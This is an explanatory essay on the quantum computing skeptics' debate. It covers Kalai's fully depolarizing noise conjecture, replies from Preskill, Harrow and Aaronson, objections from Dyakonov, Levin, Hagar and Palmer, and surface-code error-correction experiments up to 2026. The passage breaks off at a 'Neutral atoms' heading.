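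Suppose that each CNOT has a probability $t$ of fully depolarizing the two qubits it acts on, which means replacing their state with a random one. Suppose also that the two gates fail independently and that there are no other errors. A fault in the first gate affects qubits 1 and 2, and a fault in the second affects qubits 2 and 3. Faults affect both 1 and 3 only if both gates fail, which has probability $t^2$. For $t = 0.005$, that is one in 40,000. Kalai predicts that in a real device the probability will be close to $t$, about one in 200.

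The standard model still predicts a total error of $2t - t^2$, or about 1 percent, for the Bell pair, because a single fault is enough to ruin it. The two sides disagree only about how much of the noise affects both qubits jointly. Inspecting the finished pair can't reveal this, because randomizing one qubit of a Bell pair gives exactly the same state as randomizing both. Kalai credits Craig Gidney with pointing this out.

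The experimenter therefore has to treat the whole procedure as a gate and try it on other inputs. One input that distinguishes the two predictions, which Kalai uses in a proof, has qubit 1 in 0 and qubit 3 in an equal superposition. A perfect run leaves both unchanged, and a fault in one gate can spoil only one of them. In the standard model, both come out wrong with probability $t^2/4$, about six times in a million. If Kalai is right, this happens with probability around $t/4$, or once in 800 runs. Measurement errors could also make both qubits appear wrong, but independent readout errors of 1 percent per qubit would do so only about once in 10,000 runs.

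### The formal conjecture

The general version, which Kalai calls the fully depolarizing noise conjecture, needs a measure of entanglement and a measure of joint noise. Any pure state of two qubits can take the form $\sqrt{\lambda}\,|00\rangle + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,|11\rangle$ after a suitable rotation of each qubit. Its entanglement is

$$E(\psi) = -\lambda \log_2 \lambda - (1-\lambda)\log_2(1-\lambda),$$

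which is 0 for unentangled qubits and 1 for a Bell state.

For the noise, let $\mathcal{E}$ be the overall effect of noise on the machine, and let $\mathcal{D}_{AB}$ be the operation that replaces qubits $A$ and $B$ with random ones and erases their correlations with everything else. Now split the noise into a mixture,

$$\mathcal{E} = w\,\mathcal{D}_{AB} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{F},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ can be any other physically valid operation. The largest $w$ for which this is possible is the joint depolarizing weight, $w_{AB}(\mathcal{E})$. The conjecture is that each kind of hardware has a constant $c > 0$ such that, whenever the machine is meant to put $A$ and $B$ in the state $\psi$,

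$$w_{AB}(\mathcal{E}) \geq c\,E(\psi).$$

A tiny positive $c$ would make the conjecture nearly impossible to refute, so Kalai adds that $c$ is comparable to the rate at which an ordinary two-qubit gate depolarizes both its qubits.

The conjecture as stated so far would not threaten error correction. In a good code, the information is in the group as a whole, so any two qubits taken alone usually show no entanglement. Kalai (2009), in *Quantum Computers*, therefore extended the conjecture to entanglement that measurement can bring out. Two qubits have what physicists now call localizable entanglement if measuring all the others one by one would leave the two entangled. In the three-qubit state above, qubits 1 and 3 have no entanglement until the machine measures qubit 2, but their localizable entanglement is maximal. Kalai expects many pairs in a surface code, perhaps nearly all, to have substantial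 localizable entanglement. His case against quantum computers depends on this extension.

### Error synchronization

If the errors on most pairs of qubits are correlated, some rounds must have a huge number of errors. Kalai calls this error synchronization and illustrates it with a simple model. For every pair of qubits, noise hits at least one of them with probability $t$, and the three possibilities (only the first, only the second, both) are equally likely.

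Take 1,000 qubits and $t = 0.005$. Noise hits each qubit with a probability of a third of a percent, so an average round has just over three hits. Three hits make only three pairs. But the model also fixes the average number of pairs in which noise hits both qubits, and that comes to about 830 per round. The only way to average three hits and 830 pairs is for the hits to bunch, so that most rounds have few or none and a rare round has hundreds. Kalai proves that the probability of at least $K$ hits among $n$ qubits is no less than

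$$\frac{t\,(n-2K+3)}{3\,(n-K+1)},$$

provided that $K$ is less than about half of $n$ and $t$ is small. For 300 hits, this gives about one round in 1,000. With independent errors at the same rate per qubit, a round like that would never happen in practice.

No code could correct this many errors. A fully depolarized qubit has an error three times out of four, so 300 depolarized qubits mean errors on more than 22 percent of the qubits, while even flawless correction could handle only about 19 percent. A larger code wouldn't help, because the bound hardly changes as $n$ grows. In the standard theory, each increase in code distance divides the logical error rate by a constant factor, but in Kalai's model the rate would stop falling at around one in 1,000.

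*The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (2011) similarly concluded that if Kalai is right, the existing threshold theorems do not apply to real noise, and whether fault tolerance is possible becomes an open question again. The strongest part of Kalai's argument is the step from correlated errors in pairs of qubits to the failure of error-correcting codes, though his model treats every pair alike and real noise may not affect them all in the same way.

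Kalai (2016) predicted in *The Quantum Computer Puzzle (Expanded Version)* that entangled pairs of qubits would have correlated errors, that highly entangled states would have synchronized errors, and that the number of errors per qubit would grow in proportion to the size of the machine. He also predicted that logical qubits "cannot be substantially more stable than the raw qubits" that make them up.

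### Working backward from failure

Kalai arrived at the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would make error correction fail, rather than by studying a device. He then proposed that real noise is like that. Aaronson has said that Kalai takes the impossibility of quantum computing as an axiom and reasons backward, a description Kalai calls "essentially accurate".

This approach has some merit because Kalai's conjecture gives a particular number for a particular experiment, whereas the claim that noise will eventually defeat quantum computers is too vague to test. The conjecture also makes clear that believers in quantum computing assume a machine can make entangled pairs with nearly independent errors, even though the gates it uses damage qubits in pairs.

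But a conjecture chosen for its conclusion isn't evidence for that conclusion. Someone who finds quantum computers plausible has no reason to find the conjecture plausible. Kalai agrees, and writes that he never saw it as a reason for anyone to revise their prior beliefs. He told Quantum Computing Report that around 2008, colleagues had told him that people at the US National Science Foundation were concerned about investing in quantum computing when some researchers were skeptical. He replied that the skeptics' theories weren't strong enough to change anyone's mind, and that the only way to find out was to invest.

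Kalai has also changed his account of where the correlations come from. *The Argument against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature* (2020) derives them from ordinary noise models, assuming that error rates can never get low enough for error correction. The correlations then follow from the impossibility of quantum computers, so they can't also be the reason for it. By 2026 he was presenting the conjecture as a property of noise that goes beyond standard models. In *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Physical Cat States* (2026), he admits that he had recently been confused about whether standard simulations produce the effect, and says that they do not. Gidney had simulated a four-qubit example in which ordinary independent errors contradict the conjecture. The new account makes the conjecture easier to test but less likely, since it now requires noise to behave in a way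 that no accepted model predicts.

Kalai calls the conjecture structural, meaning that it limits the form the noise can take without specifying a cause. Critics have objected that for large entangled states, the limit would require noise that no known physics could produce. He replies that the state itself may then be impossible to make. For example, if the conjecture would require unphysical noise in a distance-15 surface code, he concludes that nobody can build one. Because he can reply this way, no theoretical argument about large states can refute the conjecture, though an experiment that built the code could.

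### The debate with Harrow and the replies of the theorists

Kalai and Aram Harrow debated the subject through most of 2012 on the blog of Richard Lipton and Ken Regan, where over a hundred people left more than a thousand comments. In *Flying Machines of the 21st Century* (2012), Harrow acknowledged that engineers might never get error rates low enough, or might find the machines too expensive for what they could do. He was confident only that there was no obstacle in principle.

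Harrow argued to Kalai that a case against quantum error correction must not also rule out ordinary computers, which evidently work. Kalai had given part of an answer in 2006. Suppose a machine stores a 1 as 10,000 copies, and a burst of noise replaces 9,000 of them with random bits. About half of those will still be 1s by chance. With the 1,000 untouched copies, that makes about 5,500 1s and 4,500 0s, so a majority vote recovers the bit. Nobody can store an unknown quantum state as 10,000 copies, and no quantum code survives that much noise. Synchronized errors could therefore destroy quantum information while leaving classical information intact.

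A bolder claim in Kalai's 2006 paper fared worse. He proposed that noise keeps all real quantum states "approximately local", with total entanglement, summed over every group of qubits, growing only modestly with the size of the machine. A version of this became known as Conjecture C. Harrow and the physicist Steven Flammia published counterexamples to it, though these did not affect Kalai's conjecture about pairs of qubits. In his closing statement in *Quantum Supremacy or Classical Control*, Kalai dismissed Harrow's technical arguments as weak or incorrect, except those about Conjecture C.

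Partly in response to Kalai's work, John Preskill proved that quantum computers can tolerate some correlated noise. His theorem, in *Sufficient Condition on Noise Correlations for Scalable Quantum Computing* (2012), allows noise that acts jointly on any number $k$ of qubits. Computations of any length are possible if, for every $k$, the total strength of the $k$-qubit noise acting on any one qubit during one gate is at most $\alpha^k$, where $\alpha$ is below about $10^{-5}$. With $\alpha = 10^{-5}$, noise on pairs could have a strength of $10^{-10}$ and noise on triples $10^{-15}$. (These are amplitudes, and Preskill thought the requirement much stricter than necessary.) Correlated noise therefore prevents scalable quantum computing only if it is strong, or fades too slowly as the number of qubits or the distance between them increases.

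Preskill invited skeptics to explain why no engineer could ever build a machine that met his condition. Kalai answers that the condition contradicts his conjecture, and that he doubts the rapid fading it requires. Preskill had expected this response, and wrote that his "modest results" would hardly satisfy the skeptics. The theorem does not refute Kalai, but it shows how extreme the noise would have to be.

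Kalai had suggested that noise at any moment might depend on what the computer was doing before and after that moment. In 2015, he and the mathematician Greg Kuperberg showed that fault tolerance survives noise that spreads from qubit to qubit, as long as the noise depends only on the past. To stop a quantum computer, the noise would also have to depend on gates that the machine had not yet applied, which is why they titled their paper *Contagious error sources would need time travel to prevent quantum computation*. By Kalai's account, Kuperberg considered this a successful answer to Kalai's skepticism, while Kalai thought it only clarified what an obstacle would have to look like. Kuperberg has the stronger case, at least for contagious noise, since nobody has proposed a physical reason for noise to depend on the future.

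Robert Alicki raised a different objection. In 2006 he, Daniel Lidar and Paolo Zanardi argued that three common assumptions of fault-tolerance proofs may be incompatible: gates are fast, cold fresh qubits are always available, and the environment has no memory of its past contact with the computer. Physicists can derive the lack of memory only under certain conditions, which fast gates may violate. Alicki has also argued that thermodynamics limits how long quantum information can last.

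Preskill's theorem avoids much of this because it allows the environment to have a memory and start in any state. It assumes a supply of fresh qubits, but Preskill pointed out that a noisy classical computer also needs a way to remove disorder, so a ban on fresh qubits would threaten ordinary computing too. Kalai says that Alicki's arguments did not convince most of the field and that there are substantial counterarguments. He thinks Alicki's arguments would matter again if someone showed on other grounds that fault tolerance is impossible.

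### What did Kalai predict?

In an interview with Quantum Computing Report in early 2026, Aaronson praised Kalai for "sticking his neck out" but said that experiments had proved him wrong. According to Aaronson, Kalai predicted that errors would be correlated in machines of 50 to 100 qubits running hundreds or thousands of gates. If a thousand gates are each 99.9 percent accurate and fail independently, a run should be flawless $0.999^{1000}$ of the time, or about 37 percent. Aaronson said Kalai had expected a much lower figure, but that Google, Quantinuum and others had since found results in line with multiplying the gate accuracies together.

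Kalai (2026) replied within days in *Scott Aaronson's View of my View About Quantum Computing*. He agreed that he had predicted correlated errors at that scale, but he answered the claim about overall accuracy with "No, this was not part of my predictions."

The mathematics supports Kalai. Multiplying the gate accuracies gives the probability of an error-free run, but we can infer little from it about how errors are distributed in the other runs. If errors cluster, the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, so more runs are error-free. In Kalai's model, noise misses both qubits of a pair with probability $1 - t$, whereas independent errors at the same rate per qubit would miss both with probability about $1 - 4t/3$. The experiments Aaronson cited could therefore have produced the same results even if the conjecture were true.

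Still, Aaronson's impression is understandable. Under the pessimistic hypothesis in Kalai's 2016 paper, doubling the number of qubits doubles the chance that noise corrupts any given one, and general-purpose quantum circuits fail with only "a handful of qubits". Most readers would take this to mean that large circuits do worse than one would expect from their individual gates. Kalai explains that bad events stay equally rare while each one hits more qubits, a distinction that is easy to miss. The experiments since 2019 more directly challenge his separate argument about machines without error correction.

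The two men had never agreed in advance on what to measure. "Correlated errors" could refer to the share of flawless runs, the joint noise on a pair, or the size of the largest bursts, and the same data can contradict the conjecture under one of these meanings but not the others. The proposed number of qubits has also varied. In 2006 Kalai proposed 10 to 20. *How Quantum Computers Fail* (2011) explains why two would not be enough, and his 2026 paper says that three or four could be. In 2016 he wrote that a "definite demonstration" of quantum error correction would falsify his hypothesis, and he expected serious attempts within a few years, but he didn't say how good a logical qubit would have to be. Ten years later he could say that the error-correcting codes built so far were not strong enough to refute him, and there was no agreed threshold to judge them by.

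His three-qubit example is a much better prediction. It specifies what to measure and how, and at $t = 0.005$ the two sides' predictions differ by a factor of 200. It still lacks a date and a minimum value that would count as "comparable" to $t$.

### Why the conjecture is still open

Kalai looks to a series of experiments to settle the matter, rather than "one smashing experiment". He suggests starting with three or four qubits, to see whether the joint noise on an indirectly entangled pair is closer to $t$ or to $t^2$. He would then search the records of error-correction experiments for rounds in which far too many checks fail at once. He accepts that good logical qubits would contradict the conjecture, and wrote in March 2026 that recent surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 appear, "at least superficially", to be in tension with it.

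Because the conjecture covers every kind of hardware and every way of entangling two qubits, a single experiment could in principle refute it. But experimenters have to infer noise from measurements that contain errors of their own, while the device drifts and neighboring qubits disturb one another. Finding correlated errors would be even harder to interpret, because Kalai allows that they may come largely from mechanisms engineers already know about. A device that showed them might be evidence of a law of nature or might just need a better design.

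Hardly anyone is testing the conjecture. Kalai's 2026 paper includes a critic's remark that few experimenters would spend time on something they consider so unlikely, and that Kalai would probably have to run the test himself on IBM's cloud machines or reanalyze other people's data. Kalai calls this "a fair assessment".

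## Objections from precision, scale and unknown physics

Kalai's conjecture predicts a specific number in a particular experiment, but other skeptics offered no noise model. Mikhail Dyakonov argued that a large quantum computer has too many continuous quantities for anyone to control, and Leonid Levin doubted that quantum mechanics holds for states as intricate as those in Shor's algorithm. Defenders of quantum computing asked in reply exactly where these problems would begin.

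### Too many amplitudes to control

Dyakonov first made his case in *Quantum Computing: A View from the Enemy Camp* (2001), where he called the precision that a quantum computer needs "absolutely unrealistic". He set out the full argument in 2014, saying that a useful machine would need at least 1,000 qubits, whose state has $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{300}$, amplitudes. The universe has only about $10^{80}$ protons. He also argued that every state the machine prepares will contain small amounts of unwanted states, because the amplitudes are continuous and no continuous quantity can have an exact value. He took the argument to a wider audience in 2018 with *The Case Against Quantum Computing* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. An excerpt in Slashdot's *Is Quantum Computing Impossible?* gives a range of 1,000 to 100,000 qubits for a useful machine and repeats the figure of $2^{1000}$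 parameters.

He also complained that engineers can't work from the threshold theorem, because it gives only an error rate per gate and they need a tolerance for every assumption, such as how far a gate may over-rotate a qubit, how accurately it must set the axis of rotation, and how much it may disturb neighboring qubits. His main example was an effect that he thought theorists ignored. The 0 and 1 states of a qubit usually differ in energy, so the phase between them rotates even when no gate is acting. No two qubits' phases rotate at exactly the same rate, so the phases of 1,000 qubits would drift apart more or less chaotically.

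The count of amplitudes is right, but engineers control gates rather than individual amplitudes, and each gate acts on one or two qubits. A general two-qubit gate has 15 adjustable parameters, so even a program of a billion gates has at most 15 billion settings, and nearly all of them repeat a few standard ones. Aaronson, in *Multilinear Formulas and Skepticism of Quantum Computing* (2004), compares the amplitudes to the probabilities of coin tosses. A thousand coins are easy to toss even though they have $2^{1000}$ possible outcomes, each with its own probability.

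An error in the amplitudes doesn't grow as the program runs, because quantum mechanics is linear and a gate never increases the distance between two states. If each gate is off by at most $\epsilon$, then after $T$ gates the state is off by at most $T\epsilon$, however many amplitudes it has. Error correction stops even this accumulation, since measuring the syndrome turns small drifts into rare, complete flips that the machine can undo. In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov* (2013), Aaronson treats a drifting qubit as one more source of noise, which standard methods can handle if the drift is small enough. SIGARCH, a computer architecture group, published a reply to Dyakonov's IEEE Spectrum article that says he would be "absolutely correct" about an analog machine, but that a modular digital design keeps the control problems from multiplying.

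John Preskill was more sympathetic in the comments under Aaronson's post. He agreed that theorists should do more to connect their assumptions to realistic noise, and pointed to two of his own papers that tried to do so. But he had difficulty finding any concrete objection to error correction in what Dyakonov had written.

Dyakonov issued one good challenge. He asked theorists for a complete list of operations that would preserve a single qubit for 100 or 1,000 times its natural lifetime using only imperfect gates and measurements, so that anyone could check it on a laptop. In 2014 he wrote that nobody had met it. Simulations of error-corrected memories existed by then, and the surface code thresholds came from them, but most assumed random faults rather than the small systematic misrotations that worried him.

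He also made a testable claim, that going from 5 qubits to 50 presents "hardly surmountable experimental difficulties", most probably because 5 qubits have $2^5 = 32$ amplitudes and 50 have $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. If the difficulty grew with the number of amplitudes, a 100-qubit machine would be infeasible. But Aaronson's *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* (July 2026) describes deep circuits that Google and Quantinuum have run on about 100 qubits. Those machines are still far too small and noisy for Shor's algorithm, but they are strong evidence that the number of amplitudes was the wrong measure of difficulty.

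Dyakonov's *State of the art and prospects for quantum computing* (2012) predicted that the field would soon collapse, since 20 years was the typical lifetime of a big scientific bubble. Aaronson accepted several of his premises, including that feasibility was an open question and that the press exaggerated, but couldn't see how they led to this conclusion. A month later, two other skeptics proposed to overthrow quantum mechanics, partly because quantum computers had made so little progress. In *Collaborative Refutation*, Aaronson used the name "Hype Axiom" for their assumption that anything that will ever be possible must be possible within a few years. By that reasoning, Charles Babbage's failure to finish a computer by 1835 would have been a reason to look for new laws of physics.

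### Levin and the remote decimals

Levin (2003), a computer scientist at Boston University and a founder of the theory of computational difficulty, raises the more radical objection that quantum computing needs the equations of physics to hold to more than a hundred decimal places. In an equal superposition of all the values of 1,000 qubits, for example, each amplitude is $2^{-500}$, and its first nonzero digit is 151 places after the decimal point. "We have never seen a physical law valid to over a dozen decimals," he writes in *The Tale of One-Way Functions*. He adds that the most basic laws can't all be correct to hundreds of decimals, because they contradict one another at that level of precision.

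This is why he compares Shor's algorithm to Adi Shamir's, which unrealistically assumes that numbers of any length can be multiplied in one step. Squaring a number doubles its length, so repeated squaring soon produces enormous numbers. One such number can hold a huge array of ordinary numbers, so a single operation on it can test exponentially many possible factors. Cryptographers rejected Shamir's model and went on using RSA. Levin thinks they should treat Shor's model the same way.

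But errors affect the two models very differently. The remote digits in Shamir's giant numbers hold separate pieces of data, and changing a few of them ruins the answer, whereas the 150 zeros in a quantum computer's amplitude only show that the amplitude is small. Changing every one of the $2^{1000}$ amplitudes by up to 1 percent of its size would change the probability of any later measurement result by at most one percentage point, so two or three significant digits are enough.

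Without error correction, the individual gates need more accuracy than that, but even the one part in a billion that worried Landauer's contemporaries is within Levin's dozen decimals. Shor had raised this problem himself. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, he lists precision as a resource alongside time and memory, and says that nobody knew how to beat a classical computer with a fixed level of imprecision. The threshold theorem solved this a year or so later by showing that a fixed error rate is good enough if it is low enough. The first proofs required a rate of about one in a million, while the codes of a decade later allowed about one in 100. Levin knew about error correction, but he thought it worked only for errors of "special restricted forms".

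A quantum state can be physical even if its amplitudes are tiny. Aaronson points out that 10,000 photons, each polarized at 45 degrees, have amplitudes of $2^{-5000}$, and no one doubts that this state exists.

Levin also argued that a failure would teach physicists nothing. 1,000 qubits have so many possible states that no machine smaller than the universe could recognize a typical one, so nobody could determine a malfunctioning computer's state. Aaronson replies that showing the computer is far from the predicted state would be enough to refute quantum mechanics. The states in Shor's algorithm also aren't typical, since a fairly short program produces each of them, and running that program backward should return every qubit to 0.

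The remaining part of Levin's objection is that quantum mechanics may not hold for large, highly entangled states of this kind, because physicists have not tested it on them. Aaronson calls this a serious question but adds that a replacement for quantum mechanics might just as well make computers more powerful, as some nonlinear versions of the theory would. Levin wrote that the reasons quantum computers must fail "are by no means clear" and deserve thorough investigation.

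### The Sure/Shor challenge and the $100,000 offer

In a 2004 paper, Aaronson asked skeptics for a criterion that separates every quantum state experimenters are sure they can make from the states needed to factor, say, a 500-digit number with Shor's algorithm. He called this a Sure/Shor separator. It need not be a sharp boundary, and a measure of complexity that rises steeply for the states used in factoring would be enough.

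The obvious candidates fail. Tiny amplitudes can't be the criterion, because of the photons. Entanglement among many particles can't be either, since experimenters have put superconducting currents of billions of electrons into a superposition of flowing both ways around a loop. Combining the two doesn't help. Applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit of $(|000\rangle + |111\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

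$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|000\rangle + |011\rangle + |101\rangle + |110\rangle\right),$$

and with 1,000 qubits the same step produces $2^{999}$ tiny amplitudes in an entangled state.

Aaronson then tried to show what a testable version of the skeptics' objection would look like. He proposed the hypothesis that nature allows only "tree states", though he didn't believe it himself. Tree states can be built from single qubits with a modest number of additions and combinations. He proved that some states used in error correction are not tree states, but the same result for the states in Shor's algorithm depends on an unproven conjecture about numbers.

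Existing alternatives to quantum mechanics didn't provide a separator either. In the Ghirardi-Rimini-Weber theory, superpositions collapse spontaneously, but so rarely that $10^{10}$ particles could compute for about a day before one collapse was likely. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft predicted that no quantum computer would ever factor faster than a classical machine with parts as small and fast as the Planck scale allows. That limit is very high. A cubic meter of such parts could perform more than $10^{147}$ steps a second, far more than the roughly $10^{34}$ needed to factor a 2,048-bit number by known classical methods.

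In 2012, after a dare from Kalai, Aaronson offered $100,000 to anyone who could demonstrate to his satisfaction that scalable quantum computing is impossible in the physical world. In *Whether or not God plays dice, I do*, he sets no deadline except his death. His model of a winning entry was a new framework for physics, required by experimental results, in which classical computers can efficiently simulate everything nature can do. Discovering a new kind of wavefunction collapse wouldn't automatically win, because error correction might cope with it. He would pay $5,000 to $10,000 for a proof that classical computers can match quantum ones.

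The offer shows that Aaronson was confident, but it is a poor test of who was right. He is the only judge, and no skeptic put up any money. Nobody could collect if quantum computers failed because of many separate engineering problems, which is roughly what Dyakonov expected.

### Doubting the noise without doubting the physics

Amit Hagar rejected the challenge's assumption that anyone who thinks large quantum computers are impossible must think quantum mechanics breaks down somewhere. His 2009 paper, *Active Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction*, defends a skepticism that is "neither too strong" (it accepts quantum mechanics everywhere) "nor too weak" (it doesn't depend on the state of technology). A skeptic of this kind questions only whether real noise satisfies the threshold theorem's conditions.

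In a talk that year, Hagar argued that the original proofs apply a double standard. They allow the qubits to become entangled with one another and with the helper qubits, but treat the environment at each step as if it had never interacted with the computer before. He also noted that fully characterizing the noise in a large device would take exponential resources, so determining whether a quantum computer is possible might itself require a quantum computer.

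Hagar reasons correctly that quantum mechanics can be exactly true even if every real device is too noisy for quantum computing, and that someone who believes this does not have to provide a Sure/Shor separator. Kalai could give the same answer. But Hagar argued only that this kind of skepticism was possible, and left the pessimists to make it precise. Preskill's later theorem, which allows the environment to have a memory, also weakened the charge of a double standard. In July 2026, while debating Aaronson over a new paper on quantum advantage, Hagar wrote that he was neither a skeptic nor a believer and that he refused to bet.

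### Palmer's limit of 1,000 qubits

Tim Palmer, an Oxford physicist whose main work is on chaos and climate, has supplied something close to what Aaronson asked for. Palmer (2025), in *Rational Quantum Mechanics*, keeps the Schrödinger equation but gives up the continuum. In his theory, the squared amplitudes and phases of a qubit can only be fractions with a fixed whole number $L$ as denominator, and a qubit then amounts to a string of $L$ bits. So $N$ qubits hold $N \times L$ bits, whereas ordinary quantum mechanics needs $2^{N+1} - 2$ numbers to describe them. For $L = 16$, five qubits have 80 bits for 62 numbers, but six have only 96 bits for 126. Beyond a maximum of about

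$$N_{\max} \approx \log_2 L$$

there is less than one bit for each number, and Palmer predicts that algorithms which use the whole space of states, as Shor's does, lose their advantage.

Palmer attributes the graininess to gravity. $L$ is the Planck energy, about $10^9$ joules, divided by the gravitational energy needed to separate the two versions of a qubit in superposition. Because gravity is so weak, $L$ is enormous. It is at least $10^{64}$ for an electron in a quantum dot, which gives a limit of about 200 qubits. Palmer gets 300 for photons and 400 for trapped ions, though his own value of $L$ for ions gives about 360. Even a photon whose wavelength is the distance light travels in the age of the universe gives only 1,000. The physicist Paul Davies had earlier suggested a limit of about 400 for a different reason, which is that describing a larger quantum state would take more numbers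 than the universe has bits.

These limits apply to perfect or error-corrected qubits, so a machine with a million noisy physical qubits would not refute the theory. It would take a quantum computer factoring a 2,048-bit number faster than any classical computer could. The failure should appear gradually, as noise that worsens near the limit. The University of Oxford's *Rational quantum mechanics* (2026) says that Shor's algorithm should start to fail at a few hundred error-corrected qubits.

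The weakest step in the argument is the inference that too few bits would mean losing the quantum advantage. A short program fully specifies each state in Shor's algorithm, so it isn't obvious that the state physically requires a separate bit for every amplitude, any more than 1,000 coins require one for every possible combination of heads and tails. The estimate of $L$ also draws on a model of gravitational collapse, and experiments have ruled out the simplest version of that model, according to quantum.security's summary of a critique. Palmer answers that his theory doesn't involve the energy loss those experiments looked for. Aaronson, who thinks the theory will fail, welcomed its "clear falsifiable prediction" and hoped that its supporters would not revise the prediction if experiments contradicted it.

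### How much each objection risks

| Skeptic | What goes wrong | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer | Gravity limits the information in a quantum state | 200 to 1,000 error-corrected qubits |
| 't Hooft | Classical processes underlie quantum mechanics | Computations beyond a Planck-scale classical machine |
| Kalai | Entangled qubits have joint errors, cause unspecified | Three or four physical qubits |
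| Levin | Quantum mechanics fails for intricate states | Not specified |
| Dyakonov | Too many quantities to control precisely | Not specified, though he doubted 50 qubits |
| Hagar | Real noise may violate the theorem's conditions | Not specified |

Palmer's claim is the most exposed to refutation, because he names both a cause and a scale that engineers hope to reach within years. 't Hooft also names a cause, but no foreseeable experiment could reach his limit. Kalai gives a scale but no cause, which is still enough to test his claim. Hagar's cautious claim is far more probable than Palmer's but much less informative, since almost any result is compatible with it.

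Some skeptics denied that they had to make a prediction. The computer scientist Oded Goldreich thought that preparing some quantum states must take exponential effort, but he didn't define which ones. *Are Quantum States Exponentially Long Vectors?* (Aaronson 2005) quotes his defense that skeptics need only point out that there is "no basis" for assuming a machine can handle such huge objects without effort. Aaronson places the burden of proof on the skeptics. In his 2026 exchange with Hagar, he argued that when a well-tested theory strongly predicts a result, it is naive to treat the result as unknown until someone does the experiment. His example was the World Health Organization's statement in January 2020 that there was no evidence of person-to-person spread of COVID, when everything known about the disease made such spread very likely. Hagar objected that the noise conditions don't follow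 from quantum theory in the way Aaronson's argument requires.

Quantum mechanics has passed every test for a century and is very hard to modify without contradicting existing experiments, so anyone who expects it to fail at 1,000 qubits should give a reason. But no theory guarantees that a particular device has weak, nearly independent noise. Builders have to show that by measurement, and show it again as the machines grow. Aaronson told Quantum Computing Report in 2026 that a fundamental obstacle would now have to have no detectable effect at thousands of gates but appear by the time there are millions.

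## Error-correction experiments from 2023 to 2026

Experimenters can test whether a chip's error rate is below the threshold by checking whether a larger code makes fewer errors than a smaller one. Google's 2023 result was marginal: its distance-5 surface code had errors in about 2.9 percent of correction cycles, compared with 3.0 percent for its distance-3 code. Since then, teams working with superconducting circuits, neutral atoms and trapped ions have all found that larger codes clearly reduce errors. The experiments differed greatly, and news reports have often blurred the differences.

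### Google's surface-code memory

Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, stored one logical qubit on a 105-qubit superconducting chip, using surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. The largest code used 101 qubits: 49 to hold the data, 48 to measure the syndrome, and 4 to handle qubits that leaked out of their two states. In each run, the team prepared a known logical state, measured the syndrome for up to 250 cycles, and read out the data qubits. A decoder then used the syndromes to decide whether to flip the result. The run counted as a logical error if the corrected result differed from the initial state. Because some parts of a chip perform better than others, the team averaged over nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on different patches.

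The distance-7 code had an error rate of 0.143 percent per cycle. Each increase of two in code distance divided the error rate by 2.14, which implies roughly 0.65 percent at distance 3 and 0.31 percent at distance 5. The code was "below threshold", meaning that its error rate fell as the code distance increased. Haroche and Raimond had warned in 1996 that imperfect correction would add errors, and it does, but in this experiment it removed more than it added. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

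The machine corrected errors and the team discarded no runs, but the machine only stored a qubit and did not compute with it. The team decoded the distance-7 data afterward. On a second chip, the team ran a distance-5 code for up to a million cycles with a decoder that kept up with the incoming data, which is hard because each cycle takes only 1.1 microseconds.

Others have since repeated the basic result on different hardware. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found that logical errors fell with code distance on an IBM chip that outside users can access through the cloud. Performing logical gates is harder than storing logical qubits. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes three kinds of logical gate and simulates larger versions of them. At present error rates, the gates are close to the point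 where increasing the distance stops helping, and they would improve clearly with distance only if physical error rates were halved.

### Why the exponent is (d+1)/2

The data also test the rule of thumb that a surface code's logical error rate, $\varepsilon_d$, is proportional to $(p/p_{th})^{(d+1)/2}$. The exponent is the smallest number of errors that can defeat a code of distance $d$, one more than it is sure to correct. If errors are independent and each has probability $p$, that many coincide with a probability proportional to $p^{(d+1)/2}$. A larger code also offers more places for them to occur, and dividing by $p_{th}$ accounts for this. Increasing $d$ by two means that one more error has to coincide, which multiplies the logical error rate by $p/p_{th}$. Physicists call the inverse of this ratio the suppression factor,

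$$\Lambda = \frac{\varepsilon_d}{\varepsilon_{d+2}} \approx \frac{p_{th}}{p}.$$

Google's value of 2.14 therefore means that the chip's physical errors were a little under half the threshold.

The team also tested the exponent by deliberately adding errors and measuring how fast each code got worse. The curves for the three distances crossed at about the same point, as the theory predicts. Below that point, the logical error rate rose more slowly with the physical error rate than predicted, with an exponent about 80 percent of $(d+1)/2$. The team suspects that correlated errors are the cause. At distance 7 the ideal exponent is 4, so halving the physical error rate should cut the logical error rate sixteenfold. With the measured exponent, the reduction would be only about ninefold.

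The suppression factor matters more for future machines than the error rate of any one code. At a factor of 2.14, a logical error rate of one in a million would require distance 27, or 1,457 physical qubits per logical qubit. One in a trillion would require distance 63, or nearly 8,000. *Reducing quantum error correction overhead using soft information* (2025) notes that resource estimates for large machines frequently assume a factor above 10, while superconducting memories had reached only about 2.

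### Bursts once an hour

These projections assume that the error rate keeps falling as the code grows. Google's team tested this with a repetition code, which protects against bit flips or phase flips but not both, and so can reach a large code distance with few qubits. On an earlier chip, the error rate had stopped falling at about one error in a million cycles, because a high-energy particle struck the chip about every ten seconds and disturbed many qubits at once. Google redesigned the junctions in its qubits, and that limit disappeared.

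A distance-29 code on the newer chip ran for 20 billion cycles. The logical error rate fell at first by a factor of 8.4 with each step up in code distance, then leveled off beyond distance 15 at about one in 10 billion. The team traced the worst failures to six bursts whose cause was unknown. The bursts came roughly once an hour, and each hit about 30 neighboring qubits and died away within about a millisecond.

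Both sides can cite this result. Gil Kalai tells experimenters to look for errors that affect many qubits at once, and such errors did stop the codes from improving. But the first kind of these errors had an ordinary physical cause, and a design change lowered the error floor by a factor of 10,000.

### Neutral atoms

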